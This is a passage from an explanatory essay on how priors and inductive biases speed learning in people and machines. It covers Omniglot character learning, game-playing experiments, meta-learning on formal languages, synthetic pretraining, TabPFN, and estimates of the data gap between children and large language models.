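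Networks have since caught up on recognition, though often with more training or an easier test. Many researchers asked their networks to choose between characters from different alphabets, which look less alike. They also rotated each training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted the results as new characters. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) retested one of these systems, a prototypical network, which had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version. Its error rate was 13.7% on the original test, and about 30% when it was trained on only five alphabets. The best network they list for characters from one alphabet had an error rate of 1.5%, after training on rotated and distorted copies.

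*Local Contrast Learning* (2018) claims an even better result, 98.92% correct (about 1.1% errors) on the original test after training on the same 964 characters as BPL. But *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still credits BPL with having held the best result among systems trained without altered copies, so it is unclear how comparable the claims are. There was less progress on the drawing tasks. As of 2019, according to Lake and colleagues, no new system had attempted all five Omniglot tasks.

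All these results are older than today's large models, which take both text and images. A high Omniglot score from such a model would be hard to interpret, because the dataset has been online since 2015 and the model might have seen the "new" characters in training.

### Video games with the clues removed

BPL shows how much a fitting prior helps a learner, and researchers can also measure how much worse people do when they can no longer use their priors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) made a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and opens a door. They then made versions that hid or changed particular clues but kept the layout and goal the same. A new group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

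| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| As for empty space above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
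| Objects hidden among coloured decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual clues hidden | 20 minutes |

Players were slower with misleading pictures than with plain blocks. Their knowledge of spikes and ice cream was just as strong as in the original game, but it no longer applied, so it hindered them.

General expectations mattered more than specific facts such as "keys open doors". Players relied heavily on the assumptions that objects that stand out are worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike. The second is an overhypothesis, since it lets a player who has climbed one ladder recognize the rest.

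The altered versions might have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested a program on a smaller game. The program learned by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and repeating those that led to reward. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the figure could stand on made no significant difference to the program. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network is designed to treat similar patterns alike.

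Even without many of their usual priors, people seem to learn faster than such a program. In the smaller game, people took about 3,000 actions a minute, and the program took about four million actions to succeed. At that rate, the players who needed 20 minutes for the larger game would have taken about 60,000 actions, 1.5% as many as the program, on a harder task. This comparison is rough and leaves out the many people who gave up. The players who finished also still knew how gravity and arrow keys work, and that games have goals, so the experiment cannot show how fast people would learn with no priors at all.

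The same knowledge can stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 players assumed that a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards they had missed and scored almost four times as much.

### A program that expects objects and goals

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, ran the reverse experiment, giving a program some of the expectations people bring to games and comparing its learning with people's. The program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains several kinds of objects, which may stay still, drift, chase or flee. It also assumes that events such as pushing, destroying or picking up happen only when objects touch, and that the game ends when one kind of object runs out.

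With ten kinds of objects, these assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games. EMPA gives each game the same prior probability, so identifying the right one takes about 125 bits of information. It can gather this information quickly because it learns the parts of a game separately. A block's movement is evidence about how that kind of block moves, and a collision between two objects is evidence about what happens when objects of those kinds meet. EMPA also assumes that objects of one kind behave alike and that the same collision always has the same effect. One collision can therefore establish a rule for the whole game, just as one marble can reveal the colour of all the marbles in a bag.

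Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Objects were shown to both as plain blocks of colour, so an object's appearance didn't reveal what it did. Efficiency was defined as the share of levels a player completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, sometimes better and sometimes worse. DDQN, a standard reinforcement-learning network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on *Zelda*, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 actions. DDQN took 100,000 actions to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

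A factor of ten is a loose definition of "about as fast as people", but it is small compared with the gap that EMPA closes. Unlike people, EMPA received a list of objects, positions and collisions, so it didn't have to work out from an image what was on the screen.

EMPA needed directed exploration as well as good expectations about the rules. It uses its hypotheses to decide what to try next, for example by planning a route to an object it has never touched. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this with partly random exploration, the program failed badly at games that require several steps in the right order before anything useful happens. A prior therefore helps partly by guiding the search for evidence.

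### Whether the modeller has supplied the answer

A critic could say that these learners succeed because their designers had already solved the problem for them. EMPA's hypotheses use the same description language in which the 90 games were written. BPL's designers knew that people make characters with pens. Xu and Tenenbaum built their tree of categories from similarity ratings of the objects by the same adults who had done the word-learning task. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that BPL's assumptions are controversial, and cite critical commentaries by Matthew Botvinick, by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, and by others.

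One reply is that every learner needs a bias, and writing the bias down makes it easier to test. Researchers can then remove one assumption at a time. When Lake and colleagues limited BPL to a single stroke per character, its error rate rose from 3.3% to 14.0%. The priors also leave most of the learning to be done. BPL was tested on alphabets that were not in its training data, and EMPA had to identify each game from an astronomical number of possible games.

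Explaining where the priors come from is harder. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Overhypotheses*, describe this as a common question about Bayesian models, and answer that a learner can acquire many of its priors from a level above. That level needs a prior too, but they think the regress can end, because researchers can add levels until the knowledge at the top is so simple or general that it could plausibly be innate.

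This is a good answer for the shape bias, where there is both a model of the learning and an experiment with children. It has less support in the other cases. Lake and colleagues say that the knowledge of how pen strokes produce characters is "prewired" into BPL, and only suggest that a learner might acquire it. Even Kemp and colleagues' model is given the information about which marbles came from which bag. So these models show that certain priors would be enough for fast learning, but not that people have exactly those priors, or how people got them.

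Systems with structured priors also work best when the world matches what their designers expected. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would do as well in environments that fit EMPA's hypotheses less closely. EMPA is fast because it assumes that the same collision always has the same effect, which would be false in a game where a collision sometimes opened a door and sometimes did nothing. People can still learn when such assumptions fail, but EMPA would first need a wider range of hypotheses.

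## Building a prior into a neural network

BPL and EMPA learn quickly because their designers wrote their priors by hand, but each can only handle the kind of problem it was written for. Ordinary neural networks can learn from data as messy as family conversation, but they need a great deal of it. Researchers have tried to combine these strengths by training a network on invented problems before any real data. The invented problems contain no facts about the real subject, so the network gains something more like a prior than knowledge.

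### Practising how to learn

Meta-learning, which Bencomo and colleagues used to give very different networks much the same bias, is the most direct way to do this. A common version is *model-agnostic meta-learning*, or MAML, which repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task at random from a distribution that the researchers have chosen.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on a few examples of the task.
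3. Test the copy on new examples of the same task.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the copy's errors on the test.
5. Throw the copy away and draw another task.

In symbols, step 4 is

M_new = M − γ ∇_M L(M′)

where M is the original network's starting weights, M′ is the copy's weights after training, L is the copy's error on the test, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇_M measures how the trained copy's error would change if the starting weights had been different.

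Suppose a network has only one weight, each task has a target value for that weight, and each round of training moves the weight halfway to the target. A network that starts at 0 needs five rounds to get within 0.2 of a target of 4 or 6. If it practises on tasks with these two targets, its starting weight settles at 5, and it then needs only three rounds for either. The starting weight is close to the targets that tend to come up, though it equals neither of them. On a task with a target of −6, the network that practised needs six rounds, while the one that starts at 0 still needs five.

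### From formal languages to English

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to try to give an LSTM network a bias towards simple grammatical rules. They trained it on *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. One rule might allow an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B, which gives ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on. Another might nest copies of AB inside each other, which gives AB, AABB and AAABBB. They wrote a program that builds such rules at random from a few basic operations, and rules that need fewer operations come up more often. They trained the network on 25,000 of these languages, with between 10 and 200 training strings from each.

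They then tested it on 56 formal languages that they had left out of the practice. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had already built a Bayesian program that could learn such languages from few examples. An LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples to do as well as the Bayesian program, but the LSTM that had practised came close to matching the program. It also learned each language in at most five minutes, while the Bayesian program sometimes took a week. When McCoy and Griffiths combined all 25,000 practice languages into one text and trained a network on it in the ordinary way, the network did substantially worse, so simply reading the practice strings was not enough.

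Next, McCoy and Griffiths tried English, using 8.6 million words that parents had said to their children. The practice languages had at most ten symbols and the English text had 17,096 different words, so they replaced the parts of the network that represent individual symbols with random ones. The results below for smaller amounts of text come from the 2023 preprint of their paper. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

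| Network and training text | Perplexity without practice | Perplexity after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, all the text | 19.75 | 19.66 |
| Large network, half the text | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Small network, 1/32 of the text | 57.4 | 51.2 |

With all the text, practice lowered the prediction loss by less than a hundredth of a bit per word. With 1/32 of the text, or about 270,000 words, practice lowered the small network's loss by about a sixth of a bit per word. Large networks, however, benefited most when they had a lot of text, even though a prior should matter most when data are scarce. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network needs some English to adapt a bias it formed on ten-symbol languages, and that a larger network needs more.

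The practice also made little difference to grammar, raising scores on four sets of minimal pairs by less than 1.5 percentage points. Much of the gain on two of the sets came from sentences with repeated structures, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without those sentences, the network that had practised scored 73.1% on one of these two sets and the ordinary network 73.3%. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the paper, argues that the paper's simulations do not show that networks with such priors learn English rapidly, and these figures support that criticism. The evidence that practice helps with formal languages is much stronger.

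### Whether a good starting point is a prior

Even for formal languages, researchers disagree about what the network acquired. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that it acquired useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simple rules. To recognize strings like AABB and AAABBB, a network has to count the As and check that there are equally many Bs. Counting is hard to learn from random starting weights, but a network that starts with a counter can use it in many other languages.

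Goodale and colleagues tested this by having networks practise on a single formal language, with the symbols reassigned each time. Practice on one well-chosen language could help as much as practice on 5,000, even though a network whose prior matched its practice distribution should have assigned all probability to that one language and failed at the others. Practice on collections that did not favour simple languages worked just as well. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that cannot easily learn to count.

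*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data for as long as it learns, but MAML only changes where learning begins. In the one-weight example, a network that starts at 5 and one that starts at 0 will be almost exactly equal after twenty rounds on the same task, even though going over the same data again should not reduce a prior's influence the way more data should.

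McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on small sets of 10 or 100 strings for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues increased this to between 46 and 56 passes, the network got worse at predicting new strings as it fitted the old ones more closely. Stopping early could be considered part of the prior, since it keeps the network near its starting point. A mathematical result supports a similar idea, but Well and colleagues point out that it was proved for a much simpler kind of model, and that nothing in MAML determines when to stop.

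They also checked whether the network had really learned the rule for AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, which would let it predict the end of a string with any number of As. McCoy and Griffiths's score covers only the 25 most likely strings. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As, the network got a perfect score but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. After training on 100,000 strings, it was correct up to 45 As.

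This matters less for prediction than for understanding what the network learned, because only about one string in five million has more than 38 As. The network did best after training on just ten strings, none with more than four As. It then correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 51 As. A network can hardly learn to count that far from ten short strings, so most of the ability probably came from its practice, as Goodale and colleagues would expect. The practice did give the network an inductive bias that let it learn from less data, but there is little reason to think this bias was the simplicity prior McCoy and Griffiths intended.

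### Combining familiar words in new ways

In some forms of meta-learning, the network uses examples in its input to perform a new task without changing its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used this approach in 2023 to answer a criticism made in 1988 by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that anyone who can understand "Anna loves Ben" can also understand "Ben loves Anna", and that nothing about neural networks guarantees this ability, which they called *systematicity*.

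Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small sets of instructions in made-up languages. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. The meanings change from one set to the next, so the network cannot memorize them and has to learn how to combine whatever meanings it gets. They reported that their network generalized much as people do. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) later extended the method to puzzles about shapes.

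*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that this can work because the network has practised going beyond the examples in each set, so a new set is another task of a familiar kind. The network's failures on unfamiliar kinds of task might mean that it is a poor model of people, or that people's own ability also depends on the problems they have practised.

Critics have since found that the network also fails on tasks closer to its training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports that the trained network still did not combine meanings reliably. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) finds that the method is extremely sensitive to the details of the practice data and generalizes poorly outside them. It also points out that Lake and Baroni never explain why their training should guarantee systematicity. A guarantee is a high standard, and a network could be a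 useful model of people without meeting it. The sensitivity to practice data is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes a network will acquire a general habit of combining parts.

### Brackets before English

A method that needs less computation skips the copying and testing and trains the network on artificial strings before training it on real text. A popular choice is a *k-Dyck language*, which consists of correctly matched brackets of k types. With two types, "( [ ] )" is allowed but "( [ ) ]" is not, because the round brackets close while the square ones are still open. The looser *k-Shuffle Dyck* language allows both strings, because each type of bracket only has to match on its own. The idea is that matching brackets resembles linking distant words in a sentence, such as "dog" and "is" in "The dog that chased the cats is hungry".

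*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), by Michael Hu and colleagues, found that training on k-Shuffle Dyck, a formal language of matched brackets, helps language models learn from ordinary text. In their largest experiment, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed 1.10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including the brackets, to predict text as well as an ordinary model did after a short training run of less than two billion tokens. Strings that copied only the frequencies of short bracket sequences, without the matching rule, helped less, so the rule itself was useful.

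Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, got similar reductions in training data by using strings produced by various simple algorithms. When these strings made up 0.1–0.3% of the training data, models reached the same performance with 55% of the usual amount of natural language, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

Hu and colleagues thought the brackets gave models a bias that suits grammar. But no added bias helped with every kind of rule in the PoSH-Bench experiments, and a much larger study also casts doubt on this explanation. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to seven billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. In one case, a model that had started with brackets did as well after 63 billion tokens of text as an ordinary model after 84 billion,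 and the brackets added only about 1% to the training in a full run. However, scores on BLiMP, the test of English grammar, did not consistently improve. The table shows how practice changed the scores of models with three billion weights, averaged over four kinds of training text.

| Practice task | Ten tests of reading, science and common sense | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 points | +0.5 points |
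| Brackets with markers that show which ones match | +0.9 points | +0.6 points |
| Patterns of cells that change by a fixed rule | +1.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Copying a list without its repeated items | −7.2 points | −2.3 points |

The changing cells have no grammar, yet they helped about as much as the brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues think that the first three tasks teach a model to find a particular earlier item in a sequence, which is useful for understanding long passages. The last task only requires it to know whether an item has already appeared. In support of this, models that had practised on brackets were also better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. The explanation is plausible, but four tasks are not many, and most of the models were trained only once. The BLiMP results also varied so much that a small grammatical benefit would have been easy to miss. In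 one long run, the difference between the two models went from +3.0 points to −15.5.

The benefit also depended on the text used for later training. k-Shuffle Dyck improved the average score by 1.9 points when that text was a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, but by only 0.2 when the researchers removed the web text. Perhaps the models trained without web text had seen too little ordinary prose for the tests to show much difference.

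### Learning from invented tables

*Prior-fitted networks* follow the Bayesian recipe more closely. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) describes how researchers train them. A program draws a random process from the prior and uses it to generate a set of data. The network sees part of the data and predicts the rest, and its weights change to make the prediction better. After millions of rounds, its predictions approximate

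p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where D is the data the network has seen, x is the new case, y is the answer and φ is a process that might have produced the data. The network in effect averages the predictions of all the possible processes, and gives more weight to those that are more probable given the data.

In the earlier example of the drawer of dice, after a 7, the chance of rolling an 11 next is 10/31 × 1/12 + 6/31 × 1/20, or about 3.7%. A network trained on millions of simulated drawers would learn to give roughly this answer without being taught Bayes' rule. But like the guesser in that example, it could not recognize a sixteen-sided die.

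The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It fills in missing values in a column of a table, such as whether each patient has a disease. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN was trained on about 130 million artificial tables and no real ones. The program that made them created a network of causes and effects for each table, so some columns depended on others in complicated and noisy ways. Given the complete and incomplete rows of a real table, TabPFN fills in the gaps without further training.

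TabPFN is meant for tables with up to about 10,000 rows and 500 columns, according to *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026), which uses it to predict how fast atomic nuclei decay. *Kriging prior Regression* (2025) uses it to map soil and notes that it can do very well on small datasets without tuning. A network trained without soil measurements could thus make good use of a few, because soil data have enough in common with the invented tables.

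This is also its main limitation. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) notes that the more a real table resembles those drawn from the prior, the better such a network works on it. Researchers have therefore had to write new priors for new kinds of data. *Survival In-Context* (2026) does this for studies of how long patients live, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. *TabICLv2* (2026) mentions another prior, for data whose patterns change over time. It also cites evidence that extra training on real tables can improve TabPFN. It is hard to say how much any one prior contributes. For example, *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that the second version of TabPFN changed the prior and the network's design at the same time.

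### Choosing what to practise

McCoy and Griffiths tested how networks behave outside their practice distribution. One basic operation in the practice languages makes two parts of a string match, as in ACCDACCD. They expected practice with it to increase *priming* in English, the tendency to expect a sentence like one that has just occurred. Parents often repeat themselves, and 2.8% of the sentences in the English text were identical to the one before. The networks that had practised showed more priming than ordinary ones. But when the researchers removed the matching operation from the practice languages, priming stayed about the same, so something else must have caused the increase.

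On formal languages, by contrast, removing an operation hurt the network on languages that needed it. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that their method reliably gives a network the bias they want within the practice distribution but has less predictable effects outside it.

Choosing a good distribution requires knowledge of the target. McCoy and Griffiths started with the operations in Yang and Piantadosi's program, but 94.4% of the languages these generated at random contained only one string, which left almost nothing to practise on. They replaced them with operations that produce more varied languages. The program that generates all their practice data is only 21 kilobytes, compared with hundreds of gigabytes of text for a typical language model. The program contains no English sentences, but it does contain some of what people already knew about how languages work, because researchers devised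 operations like repetition and nesting with human languages in mind.

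## How much data children and language models use, and what evolution supplied

McCoy and Griffiths's 21-kilobyte program gave a network a bias before the network had read any English. Evolution may have done something similar for children. How much evolution has to explain depends on how much less language children need than models do, which is hard to estimate.

### Counting words and tokens

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by age five. Much of this range reflects real differences between homes. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that children hear 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming eight hours of exposure a day at 3,600 words an hour. That hourly rate is the average in a set of recordings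 of children in Manchester.

Estimates for adults vary more, because some people read a lot. Frank's estimates for a 20-year-old range from 30 million to 400 million words, where the top figure is for someone who reads two or three books a week for much of their life. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, estimate 234 million from conversation alone, including the words the person says. Someone who read for 16 hours a day from birth would reach 2.1 billion.

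Developers measure training text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Many companies keep their totals secret, but DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion tokens for its V4 models in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger model, V4-Pro. Alibaba has stated 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. A child who heard 30,000 words a day, the rate assumed in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), would need about three million years to hear 33 trillion words.

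| Person | Words so far | V4-Pro's tokens per word the person has met |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 5.5 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 550,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 1.1 million |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | about 80,000 |
| Imaginary non-stop reader, aged 20 | 2.1 billion | about 16,000 |

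In mid-2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the data gap between people and leading models is close to a millionfold. He assumes that people take in 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, and that the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. With these figures, 10 trillion tokens would make the gap 50,000-fold, and a millionfold gap would require 200 trillion. He thinks neither evolution, nor the senses, nor brain size can explain a gap this large.

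The opposing view is that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already knows how objects move and what other people are likely to do, while a new network starts with no knowledge. On this view, priors from evolution and earlier experience explain most of the gap, and known improvements to training could probably close most of the rest.

### What the ratio leaves out

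A model trained on trillions of tokens learns far more than one person knows, including dozens of languages, computer code and a good deal of medicine and law. The gap is much smaller for English grammar alone, since the best BabyLM model came within a few points of individual people on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. *Baby Scale* (2026) examined models trained on transcripts from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more text, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but on word meanings and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on synthetic text.

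Patel's best argument is about single skills. After a model has finished its general training, companies still pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. The breadth of what models learn is a weaker answer to this argument, because the model has already had its general training when it starts on the skill.

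But the evidence for it is mostly what companies buy, which may be much more than a model needs. Patel himself points out that a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of conversations, so it has little reason to find out how few examples would be enough.

The ratio also leaves out everything children see, hear and touch. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated, from measurements on guinea pigs, that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake before turning twelve, one eye would send about 2 × 10^15 bits. The largest of these training texts, at forty trillion tokens, contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits if each token carries four bits that a reader could not have predicted. By this count, one eye supplies about twelve times as much information as that text.

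Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data by adulthood. Even 10 billion would cut V4-Pro's data advantage to 3,300-fold. But he doubts that the extra data matter much. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also questions their importance, because most of what the senses deliver is repetitive. A person looking at a screen, for example, receives many bits but learns little from most of them. Both essays add that blind and deaf people are generally as intelligent as anyone else.

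Blindness is good evidence that no single sense is essential. It is weaker evidence about the senses taken together, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears people talk about what is happening. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count, and a deaf child in a signing family may see conversation all day.

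Repetition makes a smaller difference. Developers of large models have mostly preferred new text to repeated text, but in 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on that much new text. A developer could therefore use about a quarter of the text, which would only reduce a ratio of 80,000 to about 20,000.

### Whether a brain-sized network would need less data

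Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any artificial network. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. If a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, which is only a guess, the brain is about 20 times as large as these models.

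Patel's answer uses a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 training runs in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Adding parameters reduces only the second term.

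The amount of computation that training takes is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the lowest loss when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At that point, the network penalty is b/a times the data penalty. Unlimited parameters would remove the network penalty, so the data penalty could grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss returned to its old level. The developer could then divide the amount of data by

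(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving doesn't depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for every model that started with the best split between size and data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original fit and published new constants in 2024. The new constants lead to a similar conclusion.

| Fit | a | b | Data saved with 20 times the parameters | Data saved with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
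| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.5-fold | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 4.1-fold | 7.1-fold |

Patel's figure of about tenfold therefore slightly overstates how much data larger networks would save. But his calculation assumes the best split between network size and training text, and companies often train a small network on extra text because small networks are cheaper to run. For a network with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed for the same performance about 55-fold with the 2022 constants and 165-fold with the later ones. The network would still need at least 90 billion tokens, or 450 times what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

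A commenter on Dwarkesh, Patel's website, objected that loss is an unfair measure because people would predict the next token much worse than language models do. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* likewise suggests that even GPT-2 predicts text better than people do. This is a serious problem for putting people on the same curve as language models. According to the formula, an infinitely large network that read 200 million tokens would predict text about as well as an ordinary one that read 1.5 billion, which is less than GPT-2 read. People apparently predict text worse than GPT-2 but understand much more, so loss is a poor measure of what they learn from their 200 million words.

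Another commenter pointed out that a small drop in loss might greatly improve some abilities, perhaps including learning from few examples. This is possible, but it is not evidence that a larger network would learn like a person. The formula supports a narrower claim, that people's advantage can't come just from a bigger network of the same kind trained the same way.

### Training with less text and more computation

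Researchers have had some success in getting more from the same text by changing how they train models. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of text, which happens to be Patel's figure for a human upbringing. The usual approach is to enlarge the network and go over the text more often, but eventually the network memorizes the text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues made the penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that with unlimited computation, a model trained this way would do as well as the usual approach does with 5.2 times as much text. That estimate already includes the benefit of larger networks, so one cannot multiply it by the seven or eight from the formula.

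Also in 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues paired related documents in a training collection. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, then added the new documents it produced to the collection. On question-answering tests, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that came from 20 times as much distinct text. The artificial practice tasks that Hu, Jiang and their colleagues used saved less text, mostly less than half of it.

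Some of the largest gains come from games. EfficientZero V2, a program published in 2024, learns a model of how a game works and uses it to try out moves in simulation. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was more than twice that of the human players used for comparison, but it beat them on only 15 of the games. It did badly on games where rewards were rare and the player had to explore. People can use what they know about keys, ladders and monsters in those games.

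All of these methods reduce the data needed by using more computation for each example. They are good evidence that some of the gap comes from developers choosing to train on more text rather than use more computation, which has been more expensive. But the measured savings for language are only around fivefold, and matching the breadth of a current model on a human amount of text would require savings of tens of thousands of times.

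### What fits into a genome

Evolution is the obvious candidate for the rest. Natural selection acted on the brains of billions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn has arguably already been through something like pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is far too small to store the result.

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and can carry two bits, so the genome can carry at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel says three gigabytes, which counts a full byte for each letter.) The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so this is 0.00006 bits per synapse. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of which neuron each synapse connects to would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome.

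The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the *genomic bottleneck* in 2019. He argued that because animals can do many things without learning them, the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain, such as a rule that neurons of one type connect to nearby neurons of another type. He suggested that the bottleneck might be useful, because it favours wiring that suits many situations over wiring that suits only one.

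Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in 2024. They used a small network as a "genome" that generated the weights of a much larger network from labels on the larger network's neurons. This method compressed some standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the large network could then perform nearly as well before any training as a fully trained one. On harder problems, the compressed wiring also helped networks learn related tasks. These results show that a small genome can encode a substantial ability, at least when the network is simple and its task is fixed.

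The size of the genome is therefore a good argument against the idea that a child is born with the equivalent of a trained model's weights, but a weak one against a strong prior that fits, because such a prior can be very compact. The genome could hold about 35,000 programs the size of McCoy and Griffiths's. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings for learning and good internal rewards, which would also be compact. Both sides think that evolution shaped how people learn. They disagree about whether that could account for a 100,000-fold gap in data, and nobody has built a compact bias that closes a gap nearly that large.

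### Evolving a network that learns quickly

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution and learning together. In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, what a network has learned affects what it passes on, and animals don't inherit what their parents learned. Midler and Vazquez wanted to avoid this, so they used the following procedure:

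1. Create a generation of networks with slightly different starting weights.
2. Train each one briefly on a task.
3. Pick the three that perform best after training.
4. Copy the weights those three had before training, add small random changes, and use the copies as the next generation.

The networks had to learn facts such as that a canary can fly and sing. An ordinary network needed 1,597 passes through the facts to reach the target score, while a network with 4,000 generations of evolution behind it needed 148. Before training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than those in the first generation, so their inherited advantage appeared only once they started to learn. Selection thus favours networks that learn quickly, whether or not they can already do the task.

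One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the procedure is very close to meta-learning with MAML, with selection in place of calculated adjustments. The reviewers rated the evidence incomplete. They asked for a comparison with networks given only a little training and some random noise in each generation, to check that selection was responsible for the results. They also pointed out that the networks evolved on the same task they were later tested on, while real evolution has to prepare animals for many tasks.

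Two further problems limit how far the result applies to children. Every network trained on the same facts, so the evolved ones needed fewer passes through the data but may not have needed less data. Each network also inherited a complete set of weights, which would not fit through the genomic bottleneck. The experiment also shows how much training evolution requires. If each generation had 100 networks, as in the version without training, the 4,000 generations used about 40 million passes to save fewer than 1,500. An animal inherits the benefit of its ancestors' evolution without having to repeat it.

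Children's own development suggests that evolution did not supply everything ready-made. If it had, they should learn words quickly from the start, but they are slow at first. Frank analysed parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

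If every hour of speech were equally useful, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. His estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With a κ of 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000.

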